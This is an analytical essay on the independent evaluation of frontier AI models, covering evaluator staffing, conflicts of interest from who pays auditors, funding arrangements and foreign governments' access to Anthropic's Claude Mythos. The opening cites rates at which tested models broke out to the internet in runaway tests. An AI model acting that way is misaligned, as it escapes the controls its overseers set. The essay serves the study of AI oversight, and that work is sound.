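The published numbers for runaway tests can't be compared. Anthropic's much lower rate, six runs out of 141,006, covers many kinds of test in which a model could have got online, while UK AISI's ten out of 122 covers one difficult challenge with the internet deliberately switched on. For a fair comparison, evaluators would have to report results for similar tasks with the same access and safeguards.

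Testing trust in evaluators needs a different experiment, in which two of them read the same confidential file separately and write down their conclusions before speaking to each other. If they usually agreed, there would be less reason to worry about relying on one. An independent lawyer with access to OpenAI's investigation file could establish whether the three dismissed researchers broke the rules, and an anonymous survey could show whether their former colleagues are now afraid to talk to evaluators.

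## Is there enough expertise to spread?

A second evaluator can check the first only if there are enough qualified people to staff both. Few people are qualified, and developers already demand a lot of them. According to thezvi, Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. That one assessment will occupy about a third of Apollo's staff.

### Headcounts, pay and time

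| Body | People | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Largest of the four |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | No team is hiring |
| METR | 30 to 35 | Six work inside Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 | Six-person team at OpenAI |

OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. Most of them don't test models for danger, but a developer can move engineers onto an urgent safety problem in a way a body with 35 staff can't.

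More money would not fix this quickly. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised substantial funding. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its job postings offered up to $503,000, which a government institute can't easily match under public pay rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, instead told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Both may be right, because METR is well known and well funded, so its main shortage is candidates, while a new evaluator has neither its reputation nor its donors. If the new evaluator does find the money, it may simply hire someone away from another evaluator.

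Short deadlines make the shortage worse. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and that he expects the time pressure to increase. If a test takes 60 days of one person's work, three people could finish it in the 20 working days that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs. Finishing it in the four days that SecureBio got with OpenAI's Astra model would take 15 people, assuming that many could work on it at once. Developers could therefore relieve the shortage by giving earlier notice, without anyone training new evaluators. They have little reason to do so because they "have all the bargaining power", as the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR.

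### General testers and rare specialists

Some of these skills are much scarcer than others. For *Going pro* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that the work takes technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that one person is unlikely to have all three in depth.

Groves and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the UK offer AI assurance, about 80 of them as specialists. Assurance includes a lot of ordinary work, such as checking hiring software for bias, that a company can do without ever testing a frontier model. This may explain why the figure is so much higher than Andrew Freedman's estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. The methods also don't carry over well. One interviewee described the practices for evaluating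 AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

A general tester has to design a fair test, get the model to perform at its best, read the records and judge how much the result shows. A good engineer or statistician can learn much of this on the job. But a person usually needs years in a laboratory to know where a beginner would go wrong in a virology protocol, or years in a security team to know how a skilled intruder moves through a company's network.

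Evaluators also need these specialists after a test, to turn a score into an estimate of harm. A body without a biologist can run somebody else's biology test, but it will struggle to interpret the result. One way to estimate harm is to break an attack into steps and give each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from people who know the field.

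Many bodies could each employ general testers and share the rare specialists. One virologist, for example, could write questions for five evaluators. Each evaluator would then hold a copy of dangerous material, unless it ran the test on a system that someone else secured.

### Staying together or spreading out

Experts who work in one place can reuse each other's software and warn each other about mistakes. They can also teach newcomers, which is hard to do from a handbook when the methods change every few months. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that a team of deep specialists does better work than a group of generalists, but the researchers warn that a small provider may not be able to afford so many hires. Seven bodies of five people would together employ as many evaluators as METR does, but most of those bodies would lack an essential specialist.

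However, a field concentrated in a few organisations can lose a lot at once. The White House stopped most of CAISI's publications with a single instruction. METR shut down nearly all its public services while it dealt with hackers in May, and a longer closure could have disrupted its work with several developers.

Many people also rely on one METR measurement. Its best-known chart plots the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes investors studying the chart for signs that AI progress is slowing, and developers competing for higher scores. In January 2026, Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR had relied on a very small, biased sample of its peers, and that many of the tasks were unrealistic.

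The sampling objection matters more for reading individual points on the chart than for estimating the growth rate. If METR's human testers were all slower than typical professionals by the same factor, every point would be too high, but the growth rate would be unaffected. If they were slow only on the longer tasks, the growth rate would be wrong too. A separate team could settle this by recruiting its own testers, but it would need available staff to do so.

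### Evidence for a shared outlook

Many evaluators gained their expertise at the companies they now examine. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

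In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, fears an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny. Kalkar and colleagues quote its view that there is "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and the staff of frontier developers, and that the two groups have "similar schools of thought" about the risks of AI.

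The article analyses policy proposals. The remarks that Kalkar and colleagues quote include no figures and do not show that evaluators with similar views make the same mistakes.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite *Going pro* for their statement that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. The paper's fifteen interviews can show that people in the field have noticed an overlap, but can't measure it. The interviewees also disagreed a good deal about what counts as an audit, who should certify auditors and whether a poor standard is better than none. People from several organisations each thought their own was best placed to develop the standards.

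That doesn't sound like a monoculture, but Groves and colleagues talked to people from across the assurance industry, including some with a background in financial services. The much smaller group that tests frontier models for catastrophic risks could still be more uniform. The two publications are also not fully independent evidence, because Miranda Bogen co-wrote both.

METR and Anthropic both once mistakenly counted a missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey as a no. METR was working from limited information that Anthropic had supplied, which is a more likely explanation than a shared outlook. Evaluators with very different opinions could make the same error if they all relied on the same company documents.

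### When evaluators miss the same fault

Suppose three evaluators each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they always miss the same faults, the chance is still 20%, so the second and third evaluators catch nothing that the first missed.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose the three share a blind spot that hides 10% of these faults. To miss 20% overall, each must also miss about 11.1% of the remaining faults. If those errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a fault is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111<sup>3</sup>, or about 10.1%.

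| Evaluators (invented figures) | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| Three, with independent errors | 0.8% |
| Three that always err together | 20% |
| Three with a common blind spot | 10.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same blind spot | 10.0% |
| The same three, plus an outsider who misses 40% of faults independently | 4.0% |

Adding a fourth evaluator from the same background, or many more, makes almost no difference because none of them can see the hidden 10%. The outsider misses twice as many faults as any of the others but cuts the risk by more than half. This is the best argument for bringing in people from fields like aviation safety or hospital laboratories, even if they need time to learn about AI.

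The example assumes that one evaluator finding the fault is enough. If the group settled disagreements by majority vote, the three insiders could outvote the outsider and the benefit would disappear. The example also leaves out false alarms, which an inexperienced outsider might raise more often.

Agreement between evaluators is weak evidence when they think alike. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* points out that if five people marking AI answers share a misunderstanding, they will agree consistently and all be wrong. Having two evaluators examine the same confidential file would give the public a better test of whether one can be trusted alone if the two had trained in different places.

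### Training, certificates and tests

The supply of capable evaluators was already lagging behind the pace of AI in 2024, according to *Ecosystem requirements* by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications. Groves and colleagues want national skills programmes to help. BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a course and certificate in AI governance.

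Courses like these could help staff the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. They will help much less in biosecurity or cyber operations, where it would be quicker to teach AI testing to existing experts. Both approaches need teachers, and the most experienced evaluators have the least time to teach.

Nearly all the interviewees in *Going pro* thought some form of certification or accreditation would be useful, although the study concludes it is "not a silver bullet". It recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, so that a certificate in auditing hiring software would not suggest that its holder can assess a model's hacking ability. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate that evaluators would have to renew periodically, as some privacy professionals do every two years, but nobody has yet set the criteria for it.

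A certificate might also reward the wrong thing. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that a company could meet parts of an international standard for managing AI by doing either very little or an enormous amount. An exam for evaluators could be just as undemanding. If people already in the field wrote the questions, the exam could also make the field more uniform, because candidates would pass by learning to think like them.

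Proficiency tests are more promising because they measure what an evaluator finds. Kalkar and colleagues take the idea from forensic laboratories, and suggest mixing simulated cases into an evaluator's normal work where possible, so that the evaluator doesn't know which cases are tests. For AI, a testing body could train a model to have a hidden fault, or put an error in a safety report, then record who spots it. If several evaluators took the same test, the results would also show how often they all missed the same fault, which would replace the invented figures in the example with real ones. Designing realistic faults would be hard, and the testing body would need some of the scarce experts.

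### Borrowing staff and making them wait

Secondments could bring in specialists sooner than training could. A hospital virologist might spend six months with an evaluator and then return to the hospital, bringing the field both knowledge and a different outlook. Staff borrowed from a developer would have more directly useful knowledge, but would add to the overlap that worries the Center for Democracy and Technology. An evaluator could limit the conflict of interest by keeping borrowed staff out of assessments of their own employer.

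Cooling-off periods reduce conflicts of interest, but they also leave fewer people available to do evaluations. How many fewer depends on how wide the ban is. If former OpenAI employees had to wait a year before assessing OpenAI, they could spend that year assessing Anthropic or Google. If they had to wait a year before assessing any developer, few would take the job, and the field would lose some of its best recruits. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a developer they have assessed, which would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. But that could put people off becoming evaluators, particularly if a developer would pay them more.

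Outsiders could also contribute without joining an evaluation body. Software security has legal protections for people who look for flaws, channels for reporting them and cash rewards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that general-purpose AI did not yet have these. These measures would allow a wider range of people to look for faults with little extra work for existing evaluators, though people without special access could test only what the public can use.

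### AI as an evaluator

AI could do some of the work that takes general testers longest, such as reading thousands of transcripts, though it was often unreliable at this in the Hugging Face investigation. Better models will make this more practical, but a person still has to know what a dangerous answer looks like to check the AI's marking.

An AI's decisions are hard to check because seeing them can influence the reviewer. Hindustan Times describes a controlled study in which people labelled material with and without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions made them no faster, but made them more confident and drew them towards the AI's choices. When researchers scored the same model against the labels made with its suggestions, its performance appeared to improve. Reviewers should therefore mark a sample before they see what the AI decided.

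The companies under evaluation also make the most capable models and often provide them free, so evaluators that automate their work become more dependent on those companies. Failure First, a little-known research site, argues that there is a conflict of interest when an OpenAI model grades the safety of OpenAI's own systems and its competitors', though it does not allege deliberate bias. Using a different company's model would reduce the conflict, but if every evaluator picked the same one, its blind spots could cause otherwise independent bodies to miss the same faults.

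### Signs of a growing pool

The number of evaluation bodies is a poor guide to how much expertise exists, because a new body can take its staff from an older one. Certificates and registrations are not much better. California's register of auditors, for example, could fill up with accountants who have never tested a model.

A useful count would group full-time evaluators of frontier models by specialism and previous employer. The pool would be growing if some evaluation bodies gained biosecurity and cyber specialists without others losing as many, and if more of these specialists came from outside the AI companies. If the pool were growing, METR would also fill its vacancies faster without raising its top salary.

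There would also clearly be people to spare if several companies released models in the same month and each got a full 20 working days of testing from a different qualified team. The Illinois audits will give an early indication in 2028, when every large developer will need an auditor at about the same time.

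## Does the payer change the findings?

Under the Illinois law, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The auditor can lose money by being harsh, because the developer may hire someone else the next year, or by being lenient, if someone later discovers what it overlooked. It has a financial incentive to be lenient when the business it expects to lose by a harsh report is worth more than the penalty it expects for a lenient one.

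### When leniency pays

Suppose a developer's contracts are worth $10 million to an auditor, and the auditor has a 30% chance of losing them if it reports a problem harshly. If it overlooks the problem instead, there is a 5% chance that someone will catch it, which would cost the auditor $40 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The harsh report costs an average of $3 million (0.30 × $10 million), and the lenient one costs an average of $2 million (0.05 × $40 million). An auditor that cared only about money would therefore be lenient.

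| Situation (invented figures) | Expected cost of a harsh report | Expected cost of a lenient report | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the auditor | $3 million | $2 million | Leniency |
| An outside body assigns the auditor at random | Nothing | $2 million | Harshness |
| The developer chooses, but rechecks raise the chance of being caught to 20% | $3 million | $8 million | Harshness |
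| The developer chooses, and the penalty comes eight years later (discounted at 10% a year) | $3 million | $0.9 million | Leniency |
| Random assignment, but the auditor's parent company has $10 million of other business with the developer and a 30% chance of losing it | $3 million | $2 million | Leniency |

Under random assignment, the developer can't replace the auditor, so a harsh report no longer costs the auditor money. The auditor still faces the expected penalty for leniency, so the developer would have to secretly pay more than $2 million for a favourable report. But someone still has to check some of the auditor's work, because otherwise the auditor could skip the tests and keep the fee.

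The last row resembles Accenture's position at Anthropic, since Accenture has a large business built on Claude.

For AI, the chance of being caught is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. With the other figures unchanged, an auditor does better by being harsh only if that chance exceeds 7.5%. Sloppy auditing of a company's accounts often comes to light when the company runs out of cash. An auditor who wrongly calls a model safe may never be found out, because the model may never cause a disaster.

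Evaluators that take no fee face a similar choice, because they can lose access if they write a harsh report. The calculation also leaves out conscience, which keeps many auditors honest even when honesty is against their interests, and self-deception, which lets a lenient auditor believe its own report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hire and pay the auditors, who visit three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions.

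For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than the measurements cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
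- In the second year, the fund paid more to auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, with many just below it. Such false readings were 80% less likely under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms.

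Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

This is the best evidence that an auditor's terms of employment can change what it reports. It does not show how much of the effect came from changing the payer, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, although the plants could already no longer choose their auditors. Rewarding accuracy therefore probably helped too, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately.

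The old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. False reporting was still widespread. An AI regime that relied on auditor rotation and licensing but let developers choose their auditors could fail in the same way.

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because 42 audit firms took part in the first year. For the hardest frontier assessments, there might be only two or three qualified evaluators to draw from. Rechecking would also be harder. An AI fund could pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of jailbreak tests, much as the colleges repeated pollution readings, but there is no measurement to repeat for the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe.

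The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to clean up once the reports were accurate. Better reports on AI models would probably achieve less if no authority could act on them. The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans or bonds that a bank divides into layers and sells to investors. The safest layer is the first to be repaid and usually has the top rating, AAA.

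*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compares one agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA was, on average, 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. For the CDOs that the model rated least favourably, it supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency raised that share to 69.4%. CDOs with larger adjustments were more likely to be downgraded later, so the analysts do not seem to have been correcting for something the model had missed.

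The banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If they disliked an agency's assumptions, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another. AI developers would have a similar advantage if they could run an auditor's tests in advance and then choose the auditor.

Griffin and Tang did not compare agencies with different payers, but the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on the agency S&P shows how payment could influence ratings. In 2005, banks complained about an update to S&P's model for CDOs. The manager in charge reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the launch, and that one bank had said S&P would lose business because of the update.

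In 2015, S&P settled with the US government and 19 states for $1.375 billion and admitted that business concerns had affected its rating models. Half of that was a federal penalty, which the Justice Department called the largest of its type that a rating agency had ever paid. But the settlement came about ten years after S&P slowed the update, so even a penalty this large may not much worry managers who expect to have left by then.

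According to HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, the head of the official inquiry into the crisis said that Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded. Falling house prices would have hurt many of these securities whoever had paid for the ratings, so the cause of the failure is harder to establish than its scale.

An earlier change in who paid for bond ratings allows a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers and about the same afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, and only for bonds whose issuers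 probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

But higher ratings can also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Bonsall argues that a contract between agency and issuer improves the flow of private information, and that higher ratings predicted higher future profits.

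The two studies are compatible if payment brought the agencies better information and also made them somewhat more generous. An AI evaluator inside a developer might similarly learn more and criticise less. But AI evaluators can get access without being paid by the developer. METR has close to an employee's access at Anthropic and takes no fee.

stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* blames a lack of skill instead. It argues that S&P had no payment-related reason to keep old ratings too high between 2007 and 2009, yet it kept them high anyway. The 2015 settlement undermines part of that argument. According to the Justice Department, S&P admitted that its executives had complained about its failure to downgrade poor assets for fear of losing business. Lack of skill may still have made the ratings worse, and a fund that assigned AI evaluators at random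 would not make them more competent.

A conflict of interest also arises when the users of a rating pay for it. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants' ratings tended to favour the investment position of the client paying them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the work. An insurer or business customer that paid for AI evaluations could also prefer a particular result, as could a donor who had campaigned for or against AI regulation.

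### Four ways to fund a reviewer

Several industries have at least partly separated paying for a review from controlling it. Kalkar and colleagues discuss four American examples as possible models for AI.

| Example | Who pays | Who selects | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The PCAOB decides whose audits to inspect, but companies still hire their own auditors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves the budget |
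| Drug review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Drug companies, by law since 1992 | The FDA does the review itself | Congress, which authorises the fees |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry | Expert committees that work independently of the funders and of one another | Either funder |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The trust holds members' contracts, and trustees must agree before one ends early | Meta can refuse to add money but can't take back what it gave |

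The PCAOB's compulsory fee is a good model for funding a body that licenses AI evaluators and reviews their work. It would do less for the evaluators' own independence, since companies still choose their financial auditors. Nor does a compulsory fee guarantee a stable budget. The PCAOB's budget fell in 2026 even though companies had not refused to pay. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, down 9.4% on the previous year, and set the fee at $306 million, down 18.4%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* says the board acted under pressure from the SEC and expected to lose 47 of its 864 positions by the end of the year.

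Drug review separates the payer from the reviewer more completely. The manufacturer runs the trials and the FDA checks the results, much as METR checks Anthropic's risk reports, but the manufacturer can't choose a different agency. This model would suit a few frontier developers well if governments had enough expert staff. It also requires a regulator that can keep a product off the market, and none of the US state laws on outside assessment gives an agency that power over AI models. A regulator that depends on fees may still want to please the industry, even though it can't lose business to a rival agency.

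The Health Effects Institute produces research rather than judging individual companies' products. Its arrangement would suit a programme to develop better AI tests, because developers have useful knowledge and no single finding would decide whether one of them can release a model. It is a weaker precedent for auditing a developer's safety claims, because either funder could withdraw after an unwelcome result.

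Meta's trust would be the quickest arrangement to copy, because one developer could set up something similar without a law or its rivals' agreement. The trust started with $130 million to cover six years, or nearly $22 million a year on average. An evaluator funded this way could publish a harsh report in the second year with little immediate risk to its funding, but by the fifth it would have to consider whether the developer would renew the money. The developer could also stop sharing its models without touching the fund, so the trust would need a matching promise of access.

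A regulator can take away a company's choice of reviewer without creating a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a financial firm to pay for an independent review and can appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a regulator would first have to define what triggers such a review for AI.

### Who pays for AI evaluations now

No comparable experiment exists for AI, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced who carried out and funded evaluations of AI models. It covered all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators they use.

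The study also found that funding for outside evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Chance alone produces some concentration. If 20 evaluators each received one grant from one of ten funders picked at random, each funder would support two evaluators on average, but some would support four or five by luck. Repeating this random draw thousands of times shows how uneven the results usually are. Chance is a poor explanation if the real pattern is more uneven than almost all of the random ones.

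Chance is a weak benchmark because funders differ greatly in wealth and interests. Comparing AI evaluation with other young research fields would better show whether it is unusually dependent on a few funders. The study could also cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a developer may leave an unflattering outside test out of its system card. The most important limitation is that the map records who paid but not whether payment made the findings more lenient.

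Payment may influence which questions evaluators ask as well as how they answer them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas. Developers may see little commercial benefit in such tests or think outsiders should do them. Either way, if developers commissioned all the evaluations, these subjects would probably get less attention.

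Some evaluators already have several kinds of customer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, among others, in *Support Us*. OpenAI paid for work on FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, and Google DeepMind later paid Epoch to evaluate a system on it. Rival customers may each object if Epoch favours the other, but both would like the test to show that AI is good at mathematics. Epoch publishes the list so that readers can take these ties into account, though it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000.

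*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, customers, funders and a regulator, some of them played by language models. The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and simulations can't replace data on real evaluators. In two runs, the evaluator came under a developer's influence, and the results did not match the paper's hypothesis. Two runs are too few to show that such influence is harmless.

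### Money that lasts

Even an honest evaluator needs enough money to stay open after a harsh report.

| Source | What keeps it coming | If one funder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors' interest in the cause | Little effect with many donors, but possible closure if one gave most of the money |
| State budget | Political support | There is usually no second government to replace it |
| Company fees | Demand for evaluations | Income falls, but so does the amount of work |
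| Investors in the evaluator | The prospect of profit | The evaluator has to find another investor or cut costs |
| Compulsory levy | The law | A company can't leave while the law covers it, but a government can cut the levy |

AI safety relies heavily on one source for its donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving as by far the field's biggest funder, with most of its money coming from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A change in one couple's priorities could therefore affect many organisations at once. METR would have fewer possible replacement funders than most, because it has a rule against taking money from developers and their employees.

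Income from donations can vary widely from year to year. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The drop in revenue does not necessarily mean that donors had abandoned it, because a non-profit may record a multi-year grant in a single year. Its reserves covered the 2024 shortfall, and what remained was enough for a little over two years at that rate of spending. In 2026 it was still working with METR inside OpenAI.

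State budgets can pay for much larger institutes, but a government can also leave one small for years, as happened with CAISI. Fee income grows more naturally with demand. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors avoid relying on one client for a significant part of their revenue and keep audits separate from consulting. There are only about five frontier developers, so even an auditor that divided its work equally among them would get about 20% of its income from each. It could reduce that share by also evaluating products for ordinary businesses.

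An auditor that also sells consulting to its client is more dependent on that client because it has more business to lose. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

Investors can pay for laboratories and staff before an evaluator has many customers. They eventually want a return, which usually means more fees from the companies it evaluates. Moody's employees told congressional hearings on the financial crisis that managers pushed them to focus on revenue and market share after the company went public. An evaluator can limit this pressure by giving its technical staff the final say over findings, but its investors may still choose the managers who set the staff's pay.

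The effect of losing a funder depends on how many others there are and whether they can leave too. Imagine an evaluator that spends $20 million a year and has $10 million in reserve. If a donor who provides 60% of the evaluator's income leaves, the reserve can cover the $12 million annual shortfall for ten months. If five developers each contribute $4 million voluntarily and one leaves, the reserve lasts two and a half years, provided the others stay. Under a levy, the law could require the remaining four to pay $5 million each, and the evaluator would lose no income.

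A levy is therefore the most durable source of funding if the law sets the rate for several years and makes that rate hard for a hostile government to cut. Donations can arrive sooner, and would still be useful later for questions that neither companies nor the government wants to ask.

### A trial for AI evaluators

A trial could settle the question for AI by testing parts of the Gujarat design separately. One group of developers would choose and pay their evaluators. A second group would choose their evaluators, but a fund would pay them. For a third group, the fund would both assign and pay the evaluators. Within each group, half of the evaluators would expect another team to recheck their work. All evaluators would get the same fee, time and access, so that better resources could not explain differences in their findings.

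The organisers would also need to know the right answers, so they could plant faults in models or safety reports. They would then compare how many faults each evaluator found, how many false alarms it raised and how serious it said the same fault was. If they checked only whether paid evaluators gave better marks, they would repeat the dispute over bond ratings, because a better mark may be correct.

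There are too few frontier developers for a large trial. Suppose evaluators chosen by developers missed 40% of the planted faults and those assigned by the fund missed 20%. The researchers would need about 80 independent results in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They could get these from smaller AI companies and simulated cases, with the same evaluators working under different terms, but the results would apply less directly to a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

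If governments or a shared fund took over Anthropic's payments to Accenture, as Anthropic thinks they eventually should, researchers could test whether the payer changes the findings on real frontier models. They could compare Accenture's findings before and after the change, using METR's as a benchmark, much as Jiang and colleagues used Moody's ratings to judge S&P's. Accenture and METR would have to start separately assessing some of the same claims before the payer changed.

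## Whose law gives a foreign evaluator access?

A fund can choose an evaluator and pay it well, but it can't give the evaluator access to a company in another country. The developer's home state has the most power over that access, because the company and most of its staff are on its territory. That state can restrict exports of a model, classify what an evaluator learns, or compel the company to hand over records, which might include a foreign evaluator's secret test questions. The evaluator's own government can fund the work but usually can't order a company abroad to cooperate.

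Most frontier developers are American, so foreign evaluators depend heavily on US law and politics. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone can run a copy. CAISI, for example, could examine GLM-5.2 without any Chinese company's consent.

If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, a foreign evaluator has three legal routes to it. The developer can agree to access by contract, which is quick, but it can refuse the next time. The two countries' governments can make a deal, but access then depends on their relationship. Or the evaluator's country can make access a condition of selling there. Only this last route works against an unwilling developer, and only if the developer wants to sell in that country.

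### Who got Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws before attackers find them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that 12 US technology companies made up the inner circle and that Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so organisations.

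Britain got access at once, and UK AISI published an assessment of Mythos about a week after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could exploit poorly secured systems but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs.

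The rest of Europe had much less information about the model. POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked but had not tested it.

Anthropic wanted to give several dozen more organisations access to its Mythos model, but White House officials rejected the plan on security grounds, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model (Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*).

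Japan got access to Anthropic's latest AI model through the US government. During a visit that ended on May 13, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Japan's government and financial institutions would get access within two weeks (The Straits Times, *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). The Japanese government later confirmed that it and some banks had access (Japan Today, *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*).

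In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeats the Financial Times' list of 14 countries. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no country in Africa or Latin America. It also omits Singapore, which has led joint tests for the International Network.

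| Who | When in 2026 | Route and terms |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 organisations, including 12 US technology companies | April | Chosen by Anthropic to find and fix software flaws |
| UK AISI | April | Voluntary testing, with a published assessment |
| Germany's BSI | April | Talks only |
| Japan's government and some banks | By June | Announced by the US Treasury Secretary; for cyber defence |
| About 150 more organisations, reportedly including NATO | From June | Anthropic's security requirements |
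| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Offered in late May, testing by September 10 | Mythos 5, after more than three months of talks |

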